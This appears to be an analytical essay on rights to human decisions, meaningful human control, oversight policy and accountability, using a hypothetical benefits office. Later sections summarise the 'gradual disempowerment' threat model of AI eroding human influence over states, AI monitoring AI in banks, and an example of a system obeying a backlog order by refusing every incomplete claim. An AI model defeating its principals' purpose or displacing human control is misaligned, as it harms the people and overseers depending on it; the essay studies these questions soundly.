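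Tasioulas disagrees that mercy cannot be codified. Judges show it for reasons, such as repentance or an abusive childhood, and an engineer could build a system that shortens sentences for the same reasons. But the system would lack the fellow feeling of a judge who knows she might have been the defendant, so the same lenient sentence would mean something different. His argument for leaving mercy to judges is easier to defend because it does not depend on predicting what machines will be unable to produce. However, it does more to preserve the meaning of mercy than its benefit to prisoners, since a prisoner released a year early gains that year whether a judge or a machine granted it.

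### Reciprocity

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson base their main argument on equality between citizens. In a democracy, they argue, people who judge others should be exposed to the same kind of judgement in turn, an ideal they call role-reversibility. An AI system can't go to prison or lose its home, so they think it should not judge people who can, however good its decisions are. Their central example is the criminal jury, whose members could one day be defendants. They suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot jurors when robots can be put on trial too.

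The argument fits criminal trials best. It could extend to other official powers over citizens, but existing institutions often fall short of the ideal. For example, a well-paid official who decides claims for help with rent is unlikely ever to need that help.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* that reciprocity serves further ends, which AI judges might achieve in other ways. For example, if the purpose is to restrain cruelty, strict sentencing limits might do so. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez maintain that reciprocity would matter even if machines became better in every utilitarian sense. Someone who values courts only for their results has little reason to agree, but the argument is much more persuasive to someone who sees a verdict as an act of self-government in which citizens judge one another.

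### Tracking and tracing

None of these arguments justifies adding a person who has no real control. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) builds on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, who hold that people control their actions when the process that produces those actions responds to reasons and is their own. Someone whose agoraphobia stops them from leaving the house to help a person in danger lacks this control, because they recognise a reason to act but cannot act on it. The paper extends the theory to actions that people carry out through machines, and gives two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

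The first, *tracking*, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans involved and to the facts that bear on them. We can test for it by asking what the system would do if those reasons or facts were different. An image classifier seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies very well, but it was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Similarly, a benefits system that refuses anyone with a gap in their payslips may agree with caseworkers until it refuses a self-employed applicant they would have approved.

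A system can follow an instruction and still defeat the purpose behind it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) draws on work by Mecacci and Santoni de Sio that distinguishes reasons close to an action, such as an intention to send a particular draft, from more distant ones. If the director orders the office to clear its backlog by Friday, a system could obey by refusing every incomplete claim, even though Parliament created the benefit to keep people housed.

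The second condition, *tracing*, requires that outcomes lead back to at least one person in the chain of design and use who properly understands the system. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) describes this understanding as both technical and moral. The person need not be in control at the last moment. For example, a drunk driver is responsible for a crash she could no longer avoid, because she chose to drink. A pilot who cannot override an automatic system in an emergency may be responsible for not checking it beforehand. If the pilot was not at fault, the designers may be responsible.

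Neither condition requires a person to take part in each decision. The reasons the system tracks may belong to a designer or a legislator. An office without caseworkers could in principle meet both conditions, if its system followed Parliament's reasons and the director understood it well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept that people can have meaningful control over a system that pursues bad goals. Their account therefore gives only limited support to reserving decisions for people. It does explain why an uninformed caseworker's signature is inadequate, since the signature adds neither tracking nor tracing. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* argues that the concept still offers too little practical guidance on how to build a system that meets the conditions.

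### Blame without control

An institution can meet a demand for an answerable person by naming someone, even if that person can do little. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such a person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technological system.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. Two of them had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated Airbus aircraft. One of them raised the nose and the plane stalled. Its angle became so steep that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the reading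 became valid and the warning started again. American headlines focused on the pilots, although Airbus had already recognised the sensor problem and begun replacing the parts.

Elish doesn't deny that the pilots made mistakes or that automation has made flying much safer, but she objects that aviation now divides control between people and machines while still holding the pilot responsible. She finds a similar pattern in the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident. The operators wrongly shut off emergency pumps, but their control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, and managers had ignored problems with clogged filters. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in 2018, the local police chief suggested that the company was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian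 and that Uber's self-driving mode disabled the car's own safety features.

Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the lawsuits targeted its manufacturer. The technicians had no sign of the fault except patients' reports of pain, and investigators had already blamed the manufacturer before the public heard about the overdoses. Elish expects moral crumple zones, where operators are blamed for failures they had little control over, mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents. Her handful of cases can't establish how common they are, but they show that the answerability argument must also require that whoever answers for a decision had the power to change it.

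*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that an organisation builds in a gap between responsibility and operational control if it gives them to different people. An understaffed benefits office should therefore either give its caseworkers more time or make the director answer for the refusals.

### Apparent and actual involvement

People outside an institution often can't tell whether a human made a decision. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, separate the appearance of human involvement from the reality, which gives four possibilities. In the benefits office they might look like this:

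| | A person can affect the outcome | No person can affect the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **A person appears to be involved** | A caseworker weighs the evidence and signs the letter | A clerk delivers the system's refusal but has no power to change it |
| **No person appears to be involved** | Hidden staff settle claims that the office describes as automatic | The office openly lets its system update addresses |

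Brennan-Marquez and colleagues give the real example of a clerk at a US vehicle licensing office who rejects a digital insurance card and has no authority to make an exception. They compare such a clerk to the shutter sound on a phone camera, which imitates a part the phone no longer has. People see a human face, so they think a good argument might work and waste their effort on someone who can't help.

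People also sometimes do work that appears to be automated. The expense-report app Expensify used online workers to transcribe receipts that customers believed a machine was reading. Google's Duplex service made phone bookings with an artificial voice, but Google acknowledged in 2019 that a human had started about a quarter of the calls.

Either kind of mismatch makes decisions harder to contest. A claimant who blames an algorithm for a hidden worker's mistake will complain about the wrong thing. Voters can't sensibly debate whether to automate a service if they don't know who or what runs it now. Hidden workers also do little for respect or answerability, since the claimant doesn't know there is anyone to address or blame.

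### In every case or only on appeal

According to Tasioulas, a right to a human decision could require an institution to let people opt out of automation, let them appeal to a person afterwards, or not automate the decision at all, even if people would prefer automation. Of these, the human intervention that Article 22 of the GDPR provides on request is closest to an appeal.

On the arguments from respect and reciprocity, a person must decide every case, at least for criminal guilt and punishment. These arguments concern who does the judging, so a later appeal to a person comes too late for a defendant whom a machine has already convicted. If reciprocity is part of how citizens govern themselves, one defendant's willingness to be judged by a machine isn't enough to justify using one.

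An appeal is usually enough to make someone answerable for an AI's decision, provided that the official who hears it examines the case, can reverse the result and takes responsibility for it. It isn't enough when the decision does harm that an appeal can't undo, such as killing someone, or stopping rent payments to a family that will lose its home before the hearing.

Mercy, too, can often be provided on request, because people can plead for it. Discretion is harder to provide on appeal, because a claimant may not know that her case is exceptional. Wood and Rebera point out that a person can notice something important without looking for it. If a machine refuses a claim and the claimant doesn't appeal, nobody has the chance to notice. The need for discretion is therefore a reason for people to review every serious refusal where the rules leave room for judgement. An accessible appeal may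 be enough for smaller or more mechanical refusals.

Tasioulas also suggests that the right may partly be a right to live in a society that reserves enough important decisions to humans, with each society largely free to choose which ones. No single benefits office could tell whether it was respecting that right, because that would depend on what courts, employers, hospitals and other agencies had already automated.

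## The case for letting the better decision-maker decide

Another view is that institutions owe people a good decision, whoever or whatever makes it, so reserving a decision for people is a mistake if a machine would make it better. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a machine-learning tool under community pressure, although the tool was very good at finding defective water pipes. The people who took over its task found them far less often. Aziz Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), gives Flint as an example of the unease behind demands for human decisions, and asks whether anything could justify turning that unease into a legal right.

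Huq starts by narrowing what a right to a human decision could mean. People choose a system's design and its training data, so every machine decision already has some human involvement. Anyone who demands a human decision must therefore want a person to look at the case after the machine has classified it. Huq examines four possible grounds for this: accuracy, participation and reasons, individual treatment, and wider harms. He concludes that none supports a general right.

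### Accuracy and opaque minds

Nobody has a right to a correct decision in every case. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, not certainty, so they will sometimes convict an innocent person. Huq therefore judges accuracy across a whole system, and argues that machines will often make fewer errors than people at tasks both can do. He worries about errors that fall mainly on one race or sex, but returning to human decisions doesn't solve this, because human errors can be just as uneven and more numerous.

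Huq argues that human minds are opaque too, which weakens the argument that people should decide because they can be understood. We can't observe someone else's thinking, and people often can't say how they reached a conclusion. Instead, we question them and check what they tell us, and investigators can test a machine in a similar way by changing its inputs. In the benefits office, the audit team could resubmit a refused claim with the gap in the address history filled in and see whether the refusal stands. It would be hard to run the same test on a caseworker who remembers the file. Machines are therefore not always harder to understand than people, but a particular system may still be too opaque for a claimant to challenge.

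### Taking part and giving reasons

Some people value being heard even when it changes nothing. Huq doubts that this can support a right to a human decision, or that a human decision-maker shows more respect than a machine. In a mass system such as welfare, a claimant may have to reveal her failings to a stranger who judges her in minutes and may simply dislike her. She might find an impersonal machine less humiliating. Huq also rejects mercy as a basis for the right, because nobody is entitled to mercy. But a person could still be entitled to ask for it.

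Participation is harder to dismiss when it could change the result. Huq describes Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was denied federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was found only when an official made the effort to check. An obvious remedy would be to let everyone rejected by an automated system appeal to a person.

Huq objects that reviewers also reverse correct refusals, and he cites studies in which probation officers' overrides made predictions of reoffending less accurate. He adds that wealth or education may be a better predictor of who appeals than the merits of the claim. He imagines undeserving "Elizabeth Taylors" appealing alongside the Catherines. A reviewer who can't easily tell them apart may give an Elizabeth Taylor money that should have gone to someone in need. Where the law lists exactly which facts count,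 new facts may make no difference. And if the system leaves out a fact that does count, he argues, the agency should add it for everyone instead of correcting one case at a time.

This last objection works well for an error that recurs across many claims, but less well for a single false record, because improving the system later doesn't house Taylor now. Huq accepts this consequence. He thinks the important question is whether the system that classified her was flawed, not whether it got her case wrong.

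Suppose the benefits system wrongly refuses 1 per cent of its 100,000 claims a year, and caseworkers would wrongly refuse 3 per cent. Using the system spares 2,000 families a year a wrongful refusal, which is a strong reason to use it. But it still wrongly refuses 1,000 families, and on Huq's view they have no right to have a person reopen their claims. The office could use the system and still hear appeals, provided its reviewers correct more errors than they add.

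### Being treated as an individual

People also object that a machine judges them by statistics about others. Huq replies that a machine can use evidence about the individual, and that human judgement relies on generalisations too. Governments justify seat-belt laws with evidence about whole populations, and he sees no reason to reject such evidence in predictions about bail or parole. He also thinks a machine's decision can have reasons even if nobody writes them down at the time, because designers have already built reasons into the machine. Officials often give no reasons, as when police stop someone in the street or the US Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal.

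He makes a limited concession about deciding what someone did in the past. Suppose a laptop's screensaver is blue 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, can reasonably guess that it is blue now, but a friend who walks past can see that it is. If the screen had been another colour, the friend would have known, while the owner would still have guessed blue. Punishing people on evidence like the owner's doesn't deter wrongdoing, because the punishment doesn't depend on what they did.

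The benefits office would make this mistake if it inferred that a claimant had lied from the fact that 90 per cent of people with similar records had lied. Huq thinks the point does little to support an individual right, since deterrence is the state's interest and most government systems make predictions. But an honest claimant surely has her own interest in a finding that depends on her conduct. Such a finding requires evidence about her, which a machine could also consider.

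### Wider harms

Automation means each use of state power takes fewer resources, so the state may use that power more often. Huq's example is a fully automated drone that can kill. If keeping a person involved led to fewer strikes without seriously harming the war effort, he thinks there might be an obligation to do so.

He also worries that machine learning gives more power to already powerful governments and large companies. But he doubts that an individual right would help much, because scattered and often vulnerable people would have to exercise it. Half a century of procedural rights in American criminal justice suggests to him that a state constrained in one way will find another way to use its power. He would rather break up concentrated power directly, and use frequent audits to stop officials from relying too heavily on machines.

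### From a right to a human to a right to a machine

Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* instead proposes a right, enforceable in court, to a well-calibrated machine decision. In statistics, a prediction is well calibrated if events given a 20 per cent chance happen about 20 per cent of the time. Huq's standard is broader, since the decision must also respect due process, privacy and equality. A claimant could use this right to challenge a badly designed or biased system, but not to demand that a person make the decision.

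Huq would not use machines for decisions that involve moral judgement, or where there is nothing suitable to predict, such as when an employer has no good measure of job performance. He considers machines most plausible for frequent decisions with plenty of past data, including those in welfare, hiring and bail, and excludes many matters that now go to trial.

In *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), Cary Coglianese endorses Huq's analysis and says people are owed a better decision, whether it comes from a human or a machine. He notes that eBay settles disputes between buyers and sellers with an automated tool, and that customers who have used it are more likely to return than those who never had a dispute. People who wait years for an agency's ruling might welcome a similar tool. Coglianese expects that people may eventually call for a right to a machine decision.

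The law professor Orly Lobel argues for automation rights, under which the law would sometimes require automation. This follows from the view that the quality of decisions is what matters. If the automated benefits system is clearly better than the caseworkers, a family wrongly refused by a caseworker has a complaint against the office for not using it. But a duty to automate needs stronger evidence than permission to automate, because a duty also stops cautious offices from waiting to see how others fare.

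A machine might be better than a person at deciding consistently. Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, cites Cass Sunstein's argument that algorithms, unlike people, can eliminate "unwanted variability in judgments", often called noise. In a noisy benefits office, a family's rent money depends partly on which caseworker opens the file. Huq gives an example from sentencing, treating the US federal sentencing guidelines as a very simple algorithm. After the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory instead of binding in 2005, differences between judges grew sharply. One study he cites found that a defendant who happened to get a harsh judge could serve six months longer.

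Removing noise is valuable, but a consistent system can make the same mistake in every similar case. Not every machine is consistent, either, since a language model may answer the same question differently on different runs.

### A judge who tosses a coin

Huq's exception for moral judgement is less secure now than in 2020, when he dismissed talk of machine judges as fanciful. Cox points out that language models can write plausible legal opinions and that some judges have experimented with using these models. She argues, however, that moral and legal uncertainty weakens both the case for human judges and the case for machines. This is uncertainty about what one ought to do, which can remain even when all the facts are clear.

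Defenders of human judges often say that only a person can give an explanation that matches the real grounds of the decision. Cox tests this with an invented lawsuit. A driverless car is careering towards a crowded junction, and a bystander named Turner hacks into it and steers it away, knowing it will hit a cyclist. The cyclist sues. Under one legal theory, Turner must pay because she used the cyclist as a mere means of saving others. Under the other, saving the crowd is a complete defence. The judge finds the theories equally likely to be correct, and a wrong ruling would be equally serious under either.

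Cox argues that the judge can rationally toss a coin but can't rationally admit it in the ruling. Both theories imply that the case has a clear answer, so a ruling based on a coin toss is wrong under either. The judge therefore publishes the legal reasons for whichever side won the toss. This explanation doesn't match how the judge reached the decision, even though the judge was conscientious and knew exactly why it came out that way. Cox thinks the same happens in less evenly balanced cases.

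Cox's argument goes further than Huq's point about opaque minds, because even a judge with perfect self-knowledge would give an explanation that didn't match her actual reasoning. It also makes the European standard look demanding, since the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling entitles people to the principles an automated system actually applied, and Cox's ideal judge would not disclose hers. But the argument fits courts better than agencies, because a caseworker with discretion can honestly write that the evidence is unclear and that she is paying for a month while the office checks.

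### Two theories held at 60 and 40 per cent

The other half of Cox's argument is directed at machines, whose builders usually fix one objective in advance even when they are unsure it is the right one. A small example with invented numbers shows what can go wrong.

A claimant is behind on her rent, and her claim is missing one document. On a strict theory of the law, the office should pay only when it has full proof. On a protective theory, the benefit exists to prevent homelessness, so the office should pay unless it has reason to doubt her. The caseworker is 60 per cent confident in the strict theory and 40 per cent in the protective one. She scores how wrong each option would be under each theory, from 0 for the right decision to 10 for a grave wrong, and weights the scores by her confidence in each theory.

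| Option | If the strict theory is true (60%) | If the protective theory is true (40%) | Expected wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 10 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.0 |
| Pay in full | 5 | 0 | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 0 = 3.0 |
| Pay for four weeks while waiting | 1 | 2 | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4 |

Paying for four weeks is the best choice, although it isn't the right answer on either theory. A letter that justified it by one theory alone would not give the caseworker's real reasons.

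If a developer builds the system around the more likely theory, the system will refuse to pay, which is the worst of the three options. Even if the law didn't allow temporary payments, paying in full would be better than refusing. With all three options available, refusing is best only when confidence in the strict theory exceeds about 89 per cent.

Cox calls this a failure to take the stakes into account. She also describes cases where two rulings are equally acceptable under the favoured theory, but one is wrong under the rival theory. The other ruling is then safe under both theories, but a system built only on the favoured theory might choose either.

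The calculation works only if both theories measure wrongs on the same scale. Cox admits that they may not share a scale, or may not have one at all, and that nobody has solved this problem. If every score under the strict theory were ten times higher, refusing would be best because it would have the lowest score, 4.0, compared with 6.8 for the temporary payment. The caseworker faces this problem as much as the developer does.

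A developer could also program the whole table into the system. Cox accepts that machines need not be certain of their objectives, and discusses newer designs that treat human objectives as unknown, act cautiously and ask questions. A benefits system designed this way might refer the claim to a caseworker. Her criticism therefore applies to systems with a single fixed objective, and would apply equally to a rigid handbook that caseworkers had to follow.

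She suggests asking how much to decide at once, which she calls the scope of choice. Drivers do well to decide in advance never to swerve for a squirrel, because they won't have time to think when one appears. Courts exist partly to confront hard cases, so it may be better for them to decide case by case. The benefits office might likewise decide each hardship claim only after someone has looked at the claimant's circumstances.

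### What "better" has to mean

An office can't choose the better decision-maker until it has decided which mistakes matter most. Suppose the system makes 1,000 wrongful refusals and 1,000 wrongful payments a year, while caseworkers make 500 wrongful refusals and 2,500 wrongful payments. The system makes fewer mistakes overall but wrongly refuses twice as many families. If one wrongful refusal is as bad as three wrongful payments, the two are equally good. If it is worse than that, the caseworkers are better. The office must also decide how much weight to give to speed, cost, giving reasons, and errors concentrated in one group.

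More data can't determine the right ratio between wrongful refusals and wrongful payments. If nobody else sets it, the developers will, perhaps by counting every error equally without noticing that they are making a choice. Under Huq's proposed right, judges might set it when they rule on whether a system is well calibrated. Since the ratio balances the security of poor families against public money, there is a good case for the minister and parliament to set it openly.

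A vote can settle a disagreement about how many wrongful payments are worth accepting to prevent one eviction, but Cox distinguishes disagreement from uncertainty. Even a ruler with no opponents might not know the right ratio. Parliament should therefore be able to revise it, and could let caseworkers depart from the system's recommendation when a mistake would do a family unusually serious harm.

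## The case for controlling institutions instead of single decisions

A third view is that who controls the institution making the decisions matters more than whether a person or a machine decides each case. Two arguments support this view. The first is that reviewing decisions one at a time protects people poorly, so human control should focus on whether an institution may use a system at all, and on what terms. The second is that governments have had to treat people tolerably partly because they needed people to do the work of governing, and AI could end that need. Someone can accept either argument without the other, and the two sometimes lead to opposite advice.

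### Justifying a system before using it

For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) collected 41 policy documents, from statutes and bills to the manuals of risk-assessment tools used in American courts. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Others require more. Washington State, for example, lets agencies use facial recognition for high-impact decisions only if people meaningfully review them. Green found that policymakers rarely cite evidence that such oversight works. When they do mention research on how people use algorithms, they mostly express doubts, especially about people relying too heavily on the machine's advice.

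Green concludes that people cannot reliably do what these policies require. He also argues that the policies themselves do harm, because a promise of human oversight makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt. When the system fails, the agency and its vendor can blame the junior official who was supposed to catch the error.

He would let an agency use an algorithm where the stakes are high only after the agency has justified that decision in writing and the public has reviewed and approved the published justification. The agency should not use a system that violates fundamental rights, suits the task badly or is untrustworthy, even with a human reviewer. If the agency plans to rely on reviewers, it must produce evidence that they can do the job and that the system improves their decisions.

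The benefits office could test its caseworkers before launch by mixing 200 recommendations it knows to be wrong into their ordinary files. Suppose they catch 60. If the system would wrongly refuse 1,000 families a year, and real errors are as easy to spot as the planted ones, caseworkers would catch about 300 of those refusals. Under Green's procedure, the office would then have to persuade the public to accept the other 700, whereas without it the office could simply promise that a caseworker will sign every letter.

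The approval procedure favours existing practice, because caseworkers can carry on without having to justify their own error rate. If caseworkers working alone would wrongly refuse 3,000 families a year, and the office would wrongly refuse 700 with the system, each year spent waiting for approval means 2,300 more wrongful refusals. A fair comparison would require the office to publish both figures.

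Public approval has limits too. A majority might approve a system whose errors fall mostly on a minority, and a busy legislature can approve a report as carelessly as a caseworker signs a letter. Even under a well-justified system, someone like Catherine Taylor, who lost housing assistance because of one false record, would need an appeal.

### What the person is for

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that lawmakers add a person to a process without working out what that person is supposed to do. They call this the MABA-MABA trap, after engineers' lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A lawmaker who sees that a machine is bad at understanding context adds a human who is good at it, and expects to get the strengths of both. But combining them also creates new work that people are often bad at, such as watching a screen for rare faults.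 Crootof, Kaminski and Price take no position on whether people or machines should decide, partly because they disagree with each other.

In the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John McCain, a mode that should have given the crew more control gave them less. The ship's new navigation system was prone to errors, so the captain used it in manual mode. He didn't know that this removed safeguards and let sailors transfer the steering from one station to another without realising it. The display showed which station was in control, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed. The ship turned unexpectedly and hit another vessel, killing ten sailors. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to putting a modified version of the same system on its destroyers.

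Crootof and her co-authors list nine roles a person might fill. The examples here apply them to the benefits office.

| Role | Purpose | A person in the benefits office who fills it |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors and bias, and adapt decisions to unusual circumstances | A caseworker who spots misread payslips |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | A supervisor who can return the office to paper |
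| Justificatory | Give reasons that make a decision more legitimate | An official who explains a refusal |
| Dignitary | Show respect for the person affected | Someone who meets a claimant before accusing her of fraud |
| Accountability | Bear liability or blame | The director, or a caseworker who takes the blame for her |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about automation | A reviewer whom the minister mentions in speeches |
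| Friction | Slow the process down | A second official who must approve large debts |
| Warm body | Protect human jobs | A caseworker whom the office keeps under a union agreement |
| Interface | Connect the system to its users | A clerk who helps claimants use the online form |

One person often fills several of these roles, but each role requires something different. Slowing the process down requires the person to take time, for example, while protecting jobs only requires them to be present. If lawmakers don't specify which role they intend, nobody can judge whether adding the person worked.

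Michigan's unemployment agency provides a test of whether human reviewers can correct an automated system's mistakes. Its MIDAS system accused people of fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes they often didn't check, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. An audit later found that 93 per cent of these fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of those a person had reviewed. After a lawsuit, the state agreed to involve a person in every fraud finding. The reviewed cases may have differed from the others, but even if review caused the entire difference in error rates, nearly half of the accusations that reviewers approved were false. Under Green's approach, the agency should not have used the system, with or without human reviewers.

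Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to regulate the person and the machine as one system, including its design, the staff's working conditions and the organisation around them. They say regulators have managed this for railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices.

### Accountability in banks

Financial regulators moved in a similar direction in 2026, largely because of AI agents, systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks on their own. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that in February, members of the industry group convened by the Bank discussed whether keeping a human in the loop would become "increasingly strained" as firms adopted agents and began using them in markets as well as back offices.

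Executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, made the point more firmly in May. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that they warned that checking individual outputs is an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI, and thought it more important to retain overall accountability. Firms should make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process, as they would have done before the technology arrived.

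In a late June speech, *Agents of change* (2026), Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, described AI capabilities as growing at an accelerating rate. She said it would probably be unrealistic to depend on a person's involvement in everything an AI agent does (Seers, 2026). She then said that finance may need more sophisticated frameworks for governance and accountability, as quoted by the law firm Burges Salmon.

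The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation draft from June, offers financial firms 12 voluntary practices. Under these practices, boards and senior managers should set the overall approach, and firms should define who is responsible for what. The amount of human oversight should depend on factors such as the risk of each use and the autonomy of the system. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, the draft treats continuous human monitoring of each agent's decisions as impractical and recommends adding AI that monitors other AI.

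Regulators still see a role for human approval. In October the Board called for more human oversight of agents and said that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person, according to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). A bank might set a payment limit in advance, so that an agent can pay routine invoices on its own but needs a person's approval above that sum.

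These proposals answer Elish's objection to blaming people who lack control, since a board has the power to change or withdraw a system. But they leave the choice of system to the firm, while Green would require public approval. Leaving that choice to the institution is easier to defend for a bank than for a welfare agency, because a dissatisfied customer can often change banks but a claimant can't choose another benefits office.

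### Why governments have needed people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their governments even if every AI system did what its operators asked. The argument about power does not depend on poor reviewing or machine errors.

Kulveit and his co-authors start from the claim that governments, economies and cultures serve human interests fairly well, but not automatically. People influence these systems openly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also without trying to, because the systems can't function without human work and thought. The co-authors suspect that we underestimate this second kind of influence because we have never seen a society without it.

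A state needs taxpayers, so it has reason to keep them productive. It also needs soldiers, and the historical sociologist Charles Tilly argued that depending on people for taxes and military service helped make states more responsive to them. Governments that needed educated workers and motivated armies had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow him. Ordinary officials apply the law with some discretion, and most citizens obey it without being forced.

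AI could remove these dependencies one at a time. If AI does most of the work, the government can draw its revenue from AI profits instead of wages. If machines do the policing, surveillance and fighting, fewer people can refuse orders, and the government can detect and stop a protest before it grows. If AI drafts and interprets the laws, fewer officials exercise discretion, and citizens may need AI to understand what the law requires.

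Governments could automate their institutions without anyone planning the overall change, because each has its own reasons to do it, such as saving money, keeping up with rival states, and employing AI officials that don't take bribes or build their own power bases. The early results might be very good, with less crime and better public services.

Voters could still elect politicians, but those politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law says, then leave other AI systems to carry them out. The politicians would then decide less in practice. A government that no longer needed its citizens' taxes or cooperation would also lose less by ignoring citizens or cutting back their rights. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss of human influence could eventually become irreversible, and even lead to human extinction.

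The earlier steps of the argument are much better supported than its conclusion. It is clear that states have depended on their people and that AI could reduce that dependence. But the argument doesn't settle the historical question of how much of a modern government's good behaviour comes from this dependence, and how much comes from constitutions, habits and beliefs that might outlast it.

### Oil money and shifted burdens

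The nearest existing comparison is with rentier states, which rely more on outside income, such as oil revenue, than on taxes. Kulveit and co-authors cite them as evidence that governments that need their citizens less become more independent of them. People who pay no tax take less part in politics, and the government can use its wealth to keep the loyalty of powerful families and the army.

Oil states are a useful but imperfect comparison. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that established institutions can survive a change in where the government's money comes from. But oil states still need human soldiers, police and officials. A government with capable AI might not, so it could become more independent of its people than any oil state has been.

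Kulveit and his co-authors warn that if the government taxed AI companies and shared out the money to make up for lost wages, it would shift the burden from the economy to the state. People who used to support the state through their taxes would depend on it for their income, so they would lose economic influence over the state while it gained influence over them. Their welfare would then depend on the government continuing to act in their interests when it had less reason to do so.

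The benefits office, for example, currently helps a minority of households with their rent, and most voters could get by if it closed. If it paid most households most of their income, whoever controlled it could put pressure on nearly everyone.

The same problem affects other remedies. Regulating what AI may publish could protect people from manipulative AI-made media, but it would also give the government more power over what citizens read and think. Giving voters more direct power over the government would make it more vulnerable to whatever was manipulating the voters. Redistribution and regulation may still be good policies, but each remedy needs its own protection against misuse.

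### Posts to keep human

Kulveit and colleagues propose rules that require human oversight of critical decisions, but they don't list the jobs people should keep. Their reasoning suggests that people should stay in any job where a government would need many of them to cooperate before it could do something terrible.

The police and army are the clearest cases. A government that wants to fire on protesters now needs many people to cooperate. If one general commands ten thousand armed drones, a human is still in the loop, but the government has only one person to persuade or replace. On this argument, it matters how many people must agree and whether they are free to refuse.

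Judges matter because they can acquit the government's opponents or order their release. Under the test, legislators would still be humans who understand what they are voting for, and they would have enough human drafters and lawyers to tell them when a bill does something other than what its sponsors promise.

Most work in the benefits office would fail the test, since a government gains little power by automating ordinary refusals. But if a minister ordered the office to stop paying everyone in a district that had held protests, caseworkers could refuse, delay or tell a journalist, whereas an automated office could carry out the order the same day. The office might therefore automate individual claims but require several independent officials to approve any instruction that cuts payments to a whole group.

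The power to refuse can also do harm. Police officers can use it to ignore crimes against people they dislike, and officials can use it to obstruct an elected government's lawful programme. People have also obeyed terrible orders, and Kulveit and his co-authors acknowledge that states relying on human cooperation have still committed genocide. Human staff make some abuses harder, but they can't be relied on to prevent them.

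The two arguments for controlling institutions can conflict. Green would have an agency drop reviewers who don't improve its decisions. The argument about power may favour keeping a person whose decisions are no better than the machine's, because she could refuse an unjust order. If a hundred agencies each justified a system and won public approval for it, each approval might be reasonable, but together they could leave the government needing very few people.

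### Machines that obey and machines that refuse

Kulveit and co-authors argue that aligning AI, meaning making it reliably do what people want, might not solve the problem, because each system could follow its instructions while society as a whole drifted away from human interests. A company's AI would serve the company and an army's AI would serve the army, but competition between such institutions could still produce results that hardly anyone wanted.

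In the police and army, obedience is dangerous because a force that reliably does what the government wants never refuses an unlawful order. Developers could build systems that reject such orders, and these systems might refuse more consistently than frightened or prejudiced people do. This is the best answer to the argument about power, and it might work if the systems' principles were public and no single group could change them. Without that protection, whoever controls the software could remove every machine's ability to refuse in one update, which is much easier than getting thousands of officers to change their minds.

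Kulveit and his co-authors also suggest giving people AI delegates to argue for their interests. But they admit that nobody has a convincing picture of how highly capable AI could run much of society while people kept real influence over it.

### Measuring the loss

If people lose influence gradually, while services improve and elections continue, it is hard to tell how much they have lost. Kulveit and colleagues concede that there is often no outside standard for judging how well a government or an economy serves people, but they propose some indicators to track.

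One proposed measure for the economy is AI's share of national income, counted separately from the shares of labour and capital. Labour's share in the United States has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century, so a steady fall would be noticeable. Two others are how many major corporate decisions AI mainly makes and how much money it spends unsupervised. For government, the proposed measures are the complexity of legislation, the role of AI in courts, policy and security, and how much democratic procedures still affect results.

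Some of these measures are easier to use than others. For example, laws can grow more complicated for reasons unrelated to AI, and most statistics would count a minister who signs whatever an AI system drafts as a human decision-maker. The paper lists as an open question how to tell AI that strengthens people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence.

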